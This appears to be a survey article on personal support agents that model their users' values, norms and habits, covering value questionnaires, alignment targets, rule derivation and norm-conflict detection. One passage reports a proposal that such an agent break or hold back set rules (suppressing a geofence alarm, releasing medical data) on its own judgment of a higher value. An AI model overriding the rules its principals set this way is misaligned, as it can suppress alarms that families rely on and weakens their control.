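# Personal AI agents that model a user's norms and values and adjust to them over time

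## What a personal agent needs to know about its user

A personal agent is software that acts for one person or supports that person's daily behaviour. Some agents remind people to take their medicine or coach them on sleep and exercise. Others monitor an elderly parent's home, or answer messages and book appointments. To be of much use, an agent needs a user model, a stored representation of its user that may consist of rules, numbers, text or learned weights. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) notes that a user model may include values, preferences, needs, and cognitive and behavioural characteristics. The user can supply these directly, for instance in a questionnaire, or the software can infer them from data.

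An agent needs to distinguish between the different things a person wants, because they can call for opposite actions on the same evening. In ordinary speech, "what she wants" covers nearly all of them.

### Values, norms, habits, goals and preferences

Take a woman who wants to stay healthy into old age. Two months ago she told her agent to get her to the pool every Tuesday evening, but most Tuesdays she comes home from work and watches television on the sofa.

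The value in this story is health, which matters to her in many situations, including at dinner and at the doctor's. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life.

In work on personal agents, a norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action in a given context. Users may set such rules for themselves, such as "swim on Tuesdays", or the rules may come from a parent, a doctor or an employer. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more strictly, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm under this definition, but putting milk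 in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. A private resolution to swim would not qualify either, since no community demands it. Both definitions tie a norm to its context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms that people named belonged to one scene only.

The sofa is an example of a habit, meaning behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation, whether or not the person wants it. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, use the word only for the mental process behind the behaviour, in which a cue triggers an impulse to act because the person has repeated the act many times in the presence of that cue. On their account, the impulse competes with others and can lose. Someone who always checks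 the phone when it buzzes may still leave it alone if the intention to do so is strong enough at that moment.

She may also have a goal, such as swimming a kilometre without stopping by the summer. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* notes that psychologists and neuroscientists both define a goal as a mental representation of an end state that the person desires. A preference is a ranking of options, which a person may state or an observer may infer from the person's choices. When asked on a Sunday, she says she prefers the pool to the sofa, but on Tuesdays she chooses the sofa.

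### Actual and desired behaviour

Her actual behaviour is spending evenings on the sofa, and her desired behaviour is swimming. An agent that learned only from what she does would find a very regular pattern, and might stop sending the reminder and start suggesting a series to watch. It would have predicted her evenings accurately, but its suggestions would be close to the opposite of what she asked for. More data of the same kind would not correct this because, as Chen and colleagues point out, behavioural data record the past and the present, and so leave out behaviour that the user wants but has not yet begun.

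People's intentions and behaviour differ a good deal when it comes to exercise. A common measure of the gap, described in *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025), is the share of people intending to act who did not. A meta-analysis by Rhodes and de Bruijn put this share at 46% for physical activity, and in *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of 1,670 students, it was 35%. In the 2026 study, 24% of all the students intended to exercise and did not, while 8% exercised regularly although they did not score as intending to. An agent that inferred intentions from current behaviour would therefore have been wrong about roughly a third of the students. The exact share should not carry much weight, because the students reported on themselves and the split depends on a cut-off on an intention scale.

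Watching and copying a user looks more promising across daily life as a whole. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in the United Kingdom and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. Habit had started 65% of the behaviours, and 76% were in line with the person's intentions. Habits therefore mostly serve people, so copying a routine would usually be harmless. It would go wrong mainly in the quarter of cases where behaviour and intention differ, which is presumably when people most want help.

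A missed swim is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that when users do not do what they planned, they may need more support or a different kind, or they may have changed their minds. In their example, a man called John gives his agent an ideal exercise schedule but later tires of it and wants more variety, including swimming. John's skipped sessions would look just like the woman's evenings on the sofa, although he needs a new schedule and she needs a better reminder. Desired behaviour also changes between the two conversations. Jekauc and colleagues cite studies in which 50% to 71% of the variation in people's intentions to be active came from changes within the same person over time. A single statement of intent from two months ago is therefore fairly weak evidence of what the user wants this Tuesday.

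### Schwartz's values and questionnaire

If behaviour is a poor guide to what matters to someone, an agent can ask them instead, as psychologists have long done. Schwartz's theory sorts values by the motivation behind them into ten kinds: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, go well together and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, pursuing novelty undermines long-standing customs, and seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others.

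Most actions serve some values at the expense of others. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of attending church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The trade-off among all these values guides the decision. An agent therefore gains little from a list of things its user cares about, since most people care about most of them. It needs a value profile, which describes how much each value matters to the user compared with the others.

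Health is not one of the ten values. Her Tuesday swim might express security, hedonism if she enjoys the water, or achievement if she likes being good at things, and each would call for different encouragement. Designers who want health, privacy or safety in a user model have to add them or work out which broader value each one represents.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the profile indirectly. Respondents read a one- or two-sentence description of a person, for example someone for whom it is important to think up new ideas and be creative, and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The version with 21 portraits takes five or six minutes. Some people give high ratings to every portrait, so researchers correct for each person's general level, for instance by subtracting the average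 of all 21 answers from the score for each value. A newer version, used in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, measures 19 narrower values with three items each.

Such a profile gives an agent's designers only an imprecise measure of a user's values. When Israeli students filled in both this questionnaire and Schwartz's older survey of the same ten values, the two scores correlated at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity, which is respectable for short scales. Schwartz also addresses the concern that people profess values without acting on them, listing many behaviours that go with value scores in the expected way, including voting, purchases and choice of occupation. But these are patterns across many people. Jekauc and colleagues, writing about intentions, warn that a relation across a group need not hold within one person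 over time, and the same caution seems right for values when the agent has a single user.

### What the agent should align with

An agent with a good value profile still needs a way to decide what to do when the profile, the user's instruction and the user's behaviour conflict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an artificial agent could align with. In the case of the woman and her pool, they are as follows.

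| Target of alignment | What the agent would do on a Tuesday evening |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Send the reminder exactly as ordered, even if she has a fever |
| Expressed intentions | Send the reminder, but not when she is ill, since she plainly did not mean that |
| Revealed preferences | Leave her on the sofa, as her past Tuesdays suggest |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would ask for with full information and sound reasoning, perhaps propose a morning swim |
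| Interests or well-being | Press for exercise because it is good for her, whatever she says |
| Values | Do what is morally right as she or her society defines it, perhaps drop the reminder because a friend needs her |

Gabriel finds problems with each of the first five. An agent that follows instructions may take them too literally, as when everything King Midas touched turned to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences are attractive because the data are at hand and the agent can respond in real time, but many different sets of wants fit the same behaviour. Someone who spends the evening on the sofa may love television, be tired, or be avoiding exercise because they dread the changing room. People also choose things that harm them, for instance through addiction, and people with few opportunities may learn to want little. Using informed preferences instead requires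 someone to correct the preferences that the agent observes, and a well-informed person can still want something harmful. Interests are a better basis, although what is good for one person may wrong another. Gabriel favours principles that are based on people's beliefs about value and combine some direction by the user with fixed limits.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a click need not benefit the person or reflect their values. Values are an imperfect guide too, because they adapt to a narrow life much as preferences do. Schwartz finds that people tend to give more importance to values they can readily attain and less to those that circumstances block. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to build on. It proposes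 treating values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. A designer can then ask about a choice the user has made and what the user was looking for in making it.

These authors also mean different things by "values". Gabriel uses the word for what is right, while Schwartz's values include power and pleasure, which nobody need approve of. Chen and colleagues side with the psychologists and leave the moral question out. They argue that a personal agent's task is to find out what its user values, mainly from what the user tells it. That is a workable starting point, but it doesn't resolve Gabriel's harder cases, where what the user wants would hurt the user or someone else.

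### The 2015 proposal for electronic partners

Much of the support that personal agents give comes with rules from the user's family and carers, so an agent has to take account of other people as well as its user. *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) starts from this point. It proposes an agent that belongs to one owner, stores norms as explicit data, and lets people around the owner change those norms while the software is running, if they have the right to. The paper sets out a vision and a research programme but presents no system or user test.

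Its main example is geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to draw a virtual fence around an area that a child or a person with dementia should not leave. Such a product contains two norms. One parent holds that the child should not leave the area, and the system must notify that parent at once if the child does. Suppose the other parent comes home early and takes the child along to buy groceries. When the child crosses the fence, the alarm frightens the first parent without making the child any safer. The product also cannot take into account the wishes of a relative who is preparing a birthday surprise for the first parent and does not want the system to reveal where the child is.

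Van Riemsdijk and colleagues think that adding exceptions, such as one for the second parent and another for birthdays, misses the problem. Which norms a family needs depends on what the person can do, which changes as dementia advances, on who belongs to the circle of carers, and on what counts as unsafe in this neighbourhood with these people present. Nobody can list all that at design time, so they propose recording the value for which someone created the norm. If the parent set the fence for safety and a trusted adult is with the child, the agent may hold back the alarm even though the child has broken the rule. This is difficult because the software must detect that the second parent is there and determine whether the first one trusts them. A wrong guess about either could suppress a necessary alarm.

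The proposal describes three groups of challenges. One group concerns interaction, starting with the language for norms, which must be rich enough for family life and simple enough for the family to understand. People must also be able to see when the agent has broken a norm, or is about to, and tell it how to respond. Developers of an earlier office assistant had found that adaptation could disconcert users when it changed the assistant's behaviour from one day to the next, even if the behaviour had improved.

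Before accepting a new norm, the agent should check whether it can comply with it while keeping the old ones, and tell people if it cannot. Later work formally defines such conflicts. The agent should also foresee violations early enough for someone to act, and learn some norms by watching. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn norms that make it more convenient to use, while people might have to state the ones that affect safety.

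The agent should sometimes break a norm for a higher value. After an accident, for example, it should release its owner's medical data to a helper even if the helper has no medical certificate. It should also refuse some uses, such as helping a school catch truants through the geofence. The authors concede that letting people change norms at any time may create new opportunities for abuse, and they do not expect anyone to solve the ethical problems completely.

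Researchers have since taken different approaches to making the record such an agent needs. Some write norms, habits and values down in an explicit model that software can reason over, much as the 2015 proposal intended. Others build the model by asking the user, through alignment dialogues in which user and agent find out why the agent's support no longer fits and correct it. A third group infers values from behaviour and conversation, an approach that has come closest to everyday use in commercial assistants with a memory of past chats. Still others argue that an agent should not copy its user's present preferences at all. Researchers disagree about how accurately people or machines can read a person's values, whether the record stays accurate as the person changes, and whether an agent that acts on the record ends up altering those values or holding the person to an earlier version of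 them.

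## Writing norms, habits and values down in an explicit model

An explicit user model consists of statements that both the user and the software can read, such as "she wants to swim on Tuesdays" or "taking an umbrella in the rain is good for his health". The electronic partners in the 2015 proposal needed such a record so that relatives and carers could change it. According to van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, an agent may enter settings its designers knew nothing about, and to adapt to the norms there, it needs someone to present them as explicit, separate rules.

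The main alternative is software that learns a user model from data. In *Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic* (2024), Wolff, de Boer and colleagues accept that such a model can be detailed and accurate, but object that its concepts often have no explicit representation. Nobody can then update them directly, and users find it hard to tell how a change will affect the agent's advice. If the woman who wants to swim on Tuesdays switches to Thursdays, she can edit one line of an explicit model and get the right reminder the same week. A model that learned only from her behaviour would need new evidence before it could adjust.

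This objection is weaker against an assistant that keeps notes on its user in ordinary sentences, because anyone can correct them. But these notes have no fixed effect on what the assistant does next. With a formal model, the agent can work out what a new rule will change and show the user those changes before adopting it.

An explicit model can also cover behaviour that has never happened. When the agent gives bad advice, it can list the statements that led to it, so the user can find the wrong one. However, someone has to supply the statements and keep them consistent.

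### Actual and desired habits

*Representing human habits* (Pasotti, van Riemsdijk and Jonker, 2016) outlines a habit support agent that keeps two models of its user. One describes the user's actual behaviour, including current habits, and the other describes the habits the user would like to have. A conflict monitor compares the two models, and the agent gives support where they differ. The agent gets its information through sensors and a user interface.

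For the woman who wants to go swimming, the model of actual behaviour might contain "coming home on Tuesday triggers television on the sofa", and the model of desired behaviour "coming home on Tuesday triggers packing the swimming bag". Both habits have the same cue, so the monitor can detect the conflict and the agent can step in when she gets home. Keeping the two models separate lets the agent continue learning from what she does in the evenings without overwriting what she wants to do. A later framework by Tielman, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, in *What Can I Do to Help You?*, also stores a person's current behaviour alongside the change they want.

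According to Pasotti and colleagues, even habits that people like can cause problems. Someone acting automatically may overlook exceptions and new possibilities, or forget halfway through why they started. Habits also depend on triggers, which can leave people feeling powerless. The scheme therefore connects habits to norms and norms to values. An agent could use these links to trace the missed swim back to health and suggest an evening walk instead, which it could not do with only a list of habits. Pasotti and colleagues list the conflict monitor among the remaining challenges, along with a single formal model for all these concepts and questions of privacy and responsibility.

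### How strong a habit is

A statement that one thing triggers another doesn't specify how strongly. Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) argue that systems for behaviour change should represent the strength of a user's habits, for instance to predict what the user will do. An agent can send a short reminder if the sofa habit is weak, but a strong habit may call for a change of surroundings, such as going to the pool straight from work.

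*Integrating Social Practice Theory in Agent-Based Models* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2020) describes what such a representation has to contain. The paper is written for researchers who simulate societies, but most of its requirements also apply to a support agent. The model should keep habits separate from intentions. It should also link each action to elements of its context (objects, places, times, other activities or other people), and the strength of these links should vary by degrees. For example, a coffee machine may trigger a coffee break slightly more strongly than a colleague does.

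People also form habits at different rates. In an experiment that Mercuur and colleagues describe, volunteers did the same thing every day in the same context and reported how automatic it felt. Automaticity rose and then levelled off, but the curve and its ceiling differed from person to person. An agent therefore cannot assume that everyone has formed a habit after a fixed number of weeks. None of the 11 agent models that Mercuur and colleagues reviewed supported context-dependent habits, reasoning about habits, or learning of habits by the individual agent.

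A habit can also persist after the behaviour stops. In a separate simulation paper, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker distinguish the suspension of habitual behaviour, which an observer can see, from a weakening of the mental connection between context and action, which nobody can see directly. Suppose the woman swims every Tuesday for two months. An agent that tracked only visible behaviour might delete the sofa from its model and then fail to predict her return to the old routine after a holiday.

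### Actions, their parts and the values they serve

Besides a user's habits, an agent that gives advice needs to know what an activity involves and why the user might do it one way rather than another. *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) uses action hierarchies for this purpose. One action is part of another if doing the larger one includes doing the smaller one and something more. Making a pizza, for example, includes several smaller actions. Parts can be necessary or optional. The method covers two layers at a time, a parent action and its parts.

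Each part can have a number for each value it affects. A positive number means the action promotes the value, a negative number means it works against it, and a missing number counts as zero. Context can change these numbers. For example, cycling promotes both health and sustainability, but cycling through snow is less healthy and just as sustainable. Each adjustment therefore applies to a particular combination of action and value. A contextual factor consists of a circumstance, an action, a value and a weight to add when the circumstance holds.

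The main example is a man with back problems whose agent advises him not to carry unnecessary things. He leaves his umbrella at home, gets caught in the rain and catches a cold. Taking an umbrella scores −1 for health, but rain adds 3, so the score becomes +2 and the agent should reverse its advice when it rains.

### Deriving norms from the numbers

Tielman and colleagues turn these scores into norms automatically. Each norm contains an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, the person it applies to, the parent action, the part in question and the circumstances in which it holds. Necessary parts are always obligations, whatever their effect on the user's values, because the parent action is impossible without them. For every optional part, the agent computes

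score = sum of the action's value numbers + sum of the weights for the circumstances that hold.

A positive score means an obligation, zero a permission, and a negative score a prohibition. The agent starts with no circumstances, then considers them one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. It adds a norm only if the extra circumstances change the score's sign.

The paper's example is preparing to drive. Finding the car keys is necessary, so the agent derives "when preparing for driving, find car keys" without any arithmetic. Taking sunglasses is optional, and the relevant values are safety and punctuality. The weights in the following table are illustrative. Sunglasses score 0 by default, bright sun adds 2 because wearing them then makes driving safer, and running late subtracts 1 because looking for them takes time.

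| Circumstances | Score for taking sunglasses | Norm when preparing for driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | You may take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | 0 + 2 = +2 | Take sunglasses |
| Running late | 0 − 1 = −1 | Do not take sunglasses |
| Bright sun and running late | 0 + 2 − 1 = +1 | Take sunglasses |

With the one about car keys, that makes five norms. On a sunny morning when the driver is late, all four norms about sunglasses apply. The agent chooses between them using the legal principle of *lex specialis*, under which a more specific rule overrides a more general one. A norm is more specific if its circumstances include all those of the other norm and at least one more. The norm for "bright sun and running late" therefore overrides the other three, and the driver should take the sunglasses. Without it, the agent would have one norm in favour and one against, neither more specific than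 the other.

By the same principle, the agent needs no norms for when something is absent. For the man with the umbrella, it derives "do not take the umbrella" and "take the umbrella when it is raining", and the second overrides the first on wet days. An agent without a weather report will therefore follow the general rule even when it is raining, and the man will get wet again.

An agent that derives norms instead of storing them directly can recalculate them when an action, a value or a circumstance changes, replacing every norm that depended on it. This is useful because, according to the paper, values are general and fairly stable, while norms are specific and change more often. The agent can also explain why a norm exists, in this case that sunglasses make driving safer in bright sun.

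### Choosing between alternatives

Sunglasses are optional, but many everyday decisions are choices between ways of doing the same thing. *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) extends the method to these choices. The alternative with the highest score becomes obligatory and the others are prohibited. If several tie for the highest score, the user may choose among them.

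In the paper's example, a person can reach the doctor by route A or route B. Route A normally scores +2 for safety because it has less traffic, but late at night its score falls by 5, to −3. If route B always scores +1 because it is quicker (a number added here for illustration), the agent would prescribe route A by day and route B late at night. It would not add a norm for rain unless rain changed which route scored higher, because the norm would otherwise have no effect on the user's behaviour. Permissions are necessary even though they demand nothing, because if the routes tie in some circumstance, only a more specific permission can cancel the general obligation to take route A.

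Users may also enter a norm by hand. The agent can then check whether it conflicts with existing norms and update its knowledge. Tielman and colleagues do not want to rely on this alone, because manual updates could leave the information incomplete and might be difficult for users. The 2019 version also treats the norm with the most circumstances as the most specific. This settles some clashes between norms whose circumstances do not overlap, although the number of circumstances is a rather arbitrary measure of a norm's importance.

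### What the numbers assume

The method depends on commensurability, the assumption that a gain in one value and a loss in another can be measured on the same scale. In the sunglasses example, if running late subtracted 3 instead of 1, the score in bright sun would be 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent would tell the same driver to leave the sunglasses behind. Few people could say with confidence whether a short delay is worth −1 or −3 when a gain in safety is worth +2. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not trivial. They reply that the derivation only requires some way of comparing how well actions serve a person's values, and that further research may find one that doesn't need a common scale. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper tests whether people agree with the norms the method produces.

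The model also has many numbers to fill in. With five optional actions, four values and six circumstances, there is room for 20 default numbers and 120 adjustments. Most would be zero in practice, but the agent cannot tell whether a zero means that there is no effect or that nobody asked. One suggestion is to question users about their habits. Moonen and Tielman, in *Linking actions to value categories*, studied whether the type of action could make this easier, since some values are more likely than others to motivate a trip to the gym, for example. Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, collects such information in conversation while the agent is in use.

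The 2018 method records how far an action promotes a value but not how much that value matters to the user, which is a more serious omission for an agent that is supposed to know its user. Tielman and colleagues left personal priorities out for simplicity and name them as one of the first things to add, perhaps by weighting the sum. In the example, the score for taking sunglasses in bright sun when late would then be 2 × the importance of safety − 1 × the importance of punctuality. A driver who values punctuality more than twice as much as safety would get the opposite norm from everyone else. A value profile that covered safety and punctuality could supply these weights. Tielman and colleagues also mention a threshold above which a value temporarily counts for less. For example, someone who has already been for a long run does not need more encouragement to be healthy that evening.

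Another problem is that adding up the circumstances treats them as independent. Rain makes an umbrella useful and wind alone may make no difference, but the two together can turn the umbrella inside out. The formula cannot express this unless someone defines "rain and wind" as a separate circumstance.

The derived norms also all have the same force. Tielman and colleagues point out that a driver who ignores the advice about sunglasses may arrive a minute late, but without the car keys will not arrive at all. They suggest adding sanctions, or ranking norms by how much they affect the user's values. The agent already has some of the information needed for such a ranking but discards it, since a score of +1 produces the same obligation as a score of +10.

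The method also cannot produce norms about what one person owes another. The hierarchy can contain "send a text", but it has no place for the person who receives it. The paper acknowledges that its norms are closer to personal preferences about one's own behaviour, and argues that a support agent has to understand its own user before it can take account of anyone else. This order is sensible, but it sets aside the norms of family and carers, which were the starting point for van Riemsdijk and colleagues. A mother's rule that her son should text her when he arrives would have to enter the model in some other way.

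With n circumstances there are up to 2^n combinations, or 1,024 for ten circumstances and more than a million for twenty. This is less of a problem when the agent only has to give advice, because it can add up the weights for the circumstances that currently hold and check the sign of the total. It needs all the combinations only to write out the complete set of norms, for instance so that the user can inspect it. But no user will read hundreds of exceptions about sunglasses, so the readability that justifies an explicit model lasts only while the model stays fairly small.

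### Priorities instead of numbers

Designers can avoid some of these numbers by asking users to rank their values instead of weighting them. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) choose norms for a society that may leave some pairs of values unranked. They express the choice as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that existing software can solve, but they still need to know how far each candidate norm promotes each value. Bench-Capon and Modgil use an ordering of values to decide when and how an agent should violate a norm, with an example from road traffic.

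Wolff and colleagues apply the idea of priorities to an agent for a single user. They write the agent's beliefs as default rules. A default rule lets the agent draw a conclusion if the rule's condition is true and the conclusion is consistent with everything else the agent has accepted. For example, the agent assumes that the user's blood pressure is normal unless it has information to the contrary. The agent first works out the context, then selects a goal, then an action, and at each stage it applies higher-ranking rules before lower-ranking ones.

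In their example, the agent recommends one exercise a day. Walking and yoga count as low intensity, running and weight training as higher intensity. High blood pressure calls for a higher-intensity workout. The user prefers yoga to walking, and running to weight training, but never has to say by how much. If her blood pressure is high, recommending any of the four exercises is logically consistent with what the agent knows, but only running respects the order of priority.

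She may reject that advice for different reasons. If her usual running route is under construction, she can add the fact that running is impossible. If she no longer wants to run at all, she can delete the rule that allows running. The agent will recommend weights in both cases, but in the first it can suggest running again once someone removes that fact from its knowledge, while in the second it should not. An agent that only observed her lifting weights for a month could not tell these cases apart.

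Other changes take more work. If a user dislikes running in the rain and the model has no concept of rain, adding this preference takes five updates. The user or the agent must record that it is raining now, add the assumption that it is normally dry, delete the old rule about running, insert a new one that applies only in dry weather, and restore its place in the order. Users would need help with this, and their changes can have effects they did not intend. Wolff and colleagues show how to add rest as a goal that applies in every context and ranks above the others. With these settings, the agent recommends rest even when the user's blood pressure is high.

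Removing a rule never leaves the agent without a recommendation that respects its priorities, but adding one can, if rules start to undermine the conditions for their own use. Finding ways to detect such loops and explain them to users is left to future work. The paper also assumes that the user and agent have already identified what is wrong with the model by communicating with each other, and the example agent had not yet been implemented. The framework includes goals and preferences but no values. If a user can no longer run or lift weights, the agent has no record of what she liked about them, so it has no basis for suggesting a rowing machine.

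### Degrees of compliance

Once a norm is in the model, the agent has to determine whether the user is following it. This is difficult because norms concern activities, such as cooking dinner, while sensors register events, such as a cupboard door opening. *A Temporal Logic for Modelling Activities of Daily Living* (Kließ, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) provides a formal language for describing how activities unfold over time, and defines coherence as carrying out an activity without interruption and in good time. An agent watching over an older person could use such a definition to notice that they began to cook and never finished.

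Most support technology treats a norm as either kept or broken. Kließ, Stoelinga and van Riemsdijk (2019), in *From Good Intentions to Behaviour Change*, ask what should happen if someone resolves to do sports at least three times a week and occasionally manages only two. Under a strict reading, that person has broken the norm. TU Delft said its project on socially adaptive electronic partners aimed to support people without making them adapt their way of living to the software. An agent that complains about every missed session would not meet that aim.

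Kließ and colleagues therefore define probabilistic norms, which break desired behaviour down into parts and specify how often each should occur. They use hypothesis testing to judge whether someone complies. As an invented example, suppose the norm is to reach three sessions in 90% of weeks. If the user meets this norm and the weeks are independent, the chance of missing the target in two or more of ten weeks is about 26%, so two bad weeks are no reason to conclude that the user has stopped complying. The chance of missing it in four or more weeks is only about 1%, which gives the agent good grounds for raising the matter after four bad weeks.

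The definition has been implemented and evaluated on an existing dataset of daily behaviour. The evaluation shows that the calculation works on real records, but not whether users would find the verdicts fair. The test is also slow. Ten weeks is a long time to wait before offering help to someone who gave up in the second week, but an agent that reacts sooner will raise more false alarms.

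## Detecting and resolving conflicts between a new norm and existing behaviour

Two norms in the model can conflict even if the user could follow each one alone. Norms come from different people at different times, and nobody compares them unless the agent does. A new norm can also conflict with the user's behaviour, either what she does now or what she wants to do. If the woman who wants to swim on Tuesdays adds the rule "no television before nine", it conflicts with what she does now, which is why she added it. If her sister asks the agent to keep Tuesday evenings free for phone calls, the request conflicts with the woman's wish to swim, and the agent should tell her so before accepting it.

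Van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest that if an agent finds no way to comply with a new norm, it could ask the person who created the norm for a solution. But the agent first needs an exact definition of a conflict.

### Conflicts between two norms

*Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) defines requests and commitments for an app that lets parents and children share their locations. One person, the creditor, sends a request to another, the debtor. If the debtor accepts, the request becomes a commitment. Each request specifies the debtor, an action (sharing or receiving a location), the third party with whom the debtor should or should not share, and a condition (a place or a period of time).

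In their example, eight-year-old Mary is going to the park alone for the first time. Her father, Paul, is worried and asks her to share her location with him when she is there. Because he has a meeting from 3 to 5 and Mary checks in all day long, he also asks her not to share it with him during those hours. Two commitments conflict if they meet all five conditions in this table.

| Condition | Park rule | Meeting rule |
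|---|---|---|
| Same debtor | Mary | Mary |
| Opposite type | Obligation | Prohibition |
| Same action | Share location | Share location |
| Overlapping third party | Paul | Paul |
| Overlapping condition | At the park | Between 3 and 5 |

Third parties overlap if at least one person is in both, as when one rule names Paul and the other names the whole family. Two periods overlap if they share some time, and two places overlap only if they are the same. A place and a period always count as overlapping, because the debtor may be at that place during that period. The app can therefore find the conflict long before Mary is at the park at four o'clock.

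The definition treats places and times cautiously, so it will produce false alarms. It would find a conflict between a rule to share when at school and a rule not to share between midnight and six, although Mary is never at school then. It also misses some conflicts. It treats places with different names as different places, so it finds no overlap between a park and the playground inside it. A rule that Paul should not receive Mary's location between 3 and 5 would have much the same effect as his request to Mary, but the app would find no conflict because the debtor and the action would differ.

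Other definitions cover more kinds of norm. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) also counts two obligations as conflicting if an agent cannot fulfil both. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a tool built by Aires and colleagues that looks for conflicts in written contracts, including those between a permission and a prohibition or an obligation. In Mary's family, a permission to switch off sharing at a friend's house would conflict with an obligation to share at all times. An agent that recorded only obligations and prohibitions could not detect this conflict.

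### Conflicts between a norm and a desired behaviour

The agent cannot use the five conditions alone to detect that cycling to work conflicts with driving to work, because these are different actions. It also has to know that doing one excludes the other. In *What Can I Do to Help You?*, Tielman and colleagues store this knowledge in a behaviour diagram, a tree in which larger actions branch into smaller ones. Some branches are exclusive choices, where a person does exactly one of the smaller actions. Others are inclusive choices, where the person does one or more. A third type divides an action into parts, which may be mandatory or optional.

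Their example is Bob, who drives to work and wants to start cycling. At the top of his diagram is going to work, with an exclusive choice between car and bicycle. Cycling has two mandatory parts, getting the bicycle keys and riding the route, and one optional part, putting on a raincoat. The agent records which actions Bob wants to change and which he wants to keep as they are. He may have no stated wish about the rest. It then tests whether his wish is achievable:

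1. It takes Bob's current behaviour, which is going to work by car.
2. It makes the change he asked for. Bob now goes by car and by bicycle at once, which breaks the exclusive choice, and he cycles without getting his keys or riding the route.
3. It looks for a repair, meaning further changes that make the behaviour fit the diagram again. A repair may only alter actions about which Bob has stated no wish, and it must be minimal, with no change that it could do without.
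4. If at least one repair works, the wish is achievable.

Here a repair exists. Bob stops driving, gets his bicycle keys and rides the route.

Now suppose that Bob's partner worries about the traffic and gives the agent a new norm that Bob should keep driving to work. The agent marks driving as an action to keep and runs the test again. Bob's wish requires cycling and the norm requires driving, but the diagram allows only one of them. No repair may alter either, and changing the other actions does not help. The agent has found a conflict, which it can report to Bob and his partner before adopting the norm.

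Tielman and colleagues developed the test for a single user's wishes. They say a system should point out when someone wants to cycle and drive at the same time. They do not apply the test to norms from other people, but the calculation for those norms would be the same, since only the origin of the "keep" mark differs.

A behaviour diagram describes one typical way of doing something and cannot represent times of day. If Bob's partner wanted him to drive only when he travels before six in the morning, when the roads are dark, the achievability test would still report a conflict, although he could cycle on days when he started work later. The conditions that Kayal and colleagues attach to norms would capture the hours, but not the fact that Bob can't both drive and cycle on the same trip. An agent therefore needs both kinds of knowledge. It could first check when the norm and the desired behaviour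 both apply, and then run the achievability test only for those occasions.

### What people made of the diagrams

Tielman and colleagues surveyed 120 people recruited online about whether the reasoning behind the diagrams made sense to them. The survey covered how to support a change, not how to detect conflicts. It distinguished between causes, which are changes that necessarily bring about the desired change, and possible obstacles, which are changes it requires. For Bob, stopping driving is a cause of cycling if he keeps going to work, and getting the bicycle keys is a possible obstacle.

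Participants rated how helpful a system would be if it supported the causes, the possible obstacles, both or neither. The table shows the mean ratings, where zero is neutral.

| Type of branch | Obstacles | Causes | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive choice | 6.00 | −0.48 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| Inclusive choice | 6.26 | 5.90 | 7.45 | 0.46 |
| Parts | 6.70 | 5.98 | 7.86 | 0.66 |

Participants found both kinds of support helpful except in the exclusive choice, where the rating for causes did not differ significantly from neutral. The cause in that scenario was to stop the larger action altogether, much as Bob could stop driving to work by no longer going to work. Tielman and colleagues therefore changed the framework so that, if someone wants to stop one way of doing something, the agent assumes they want to keep doing the thing itself.

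This assumption also affects which conflicts an agent can find. Suppose Bob wants to stop driving and his doctor's norm forbids cycling. Under the assumption, no repair exists and the agent reports a conflict, whereas without it the test would count staying at home as a repair.

In another part of the survey, participants saw small diagrams and chose which other changes would help with a given change. Each scenario drew an average of 5.14 different combinations of answers. Participants reached consensus, defined as the most common answer leading the next by at least 10%, in 11 of the 22 scenarios and in none of the seven that divided an action into parts. People evidently read the same diagram in different ways, so an agent should probably check the relevant branch with its user before telling a relative that a norm is impossible to follow.

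### Rules for choosing between norms

Once an agent has found a conflict, somebody has to decide which norm takes precedence. Lawyers and computer scientists have general rules for this, which may favour the newer norm (*lex posterior*), the more specific one (*lex specialis*) or the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*). The agent can also narrow the scope of a norm so that the two no longer overlap.

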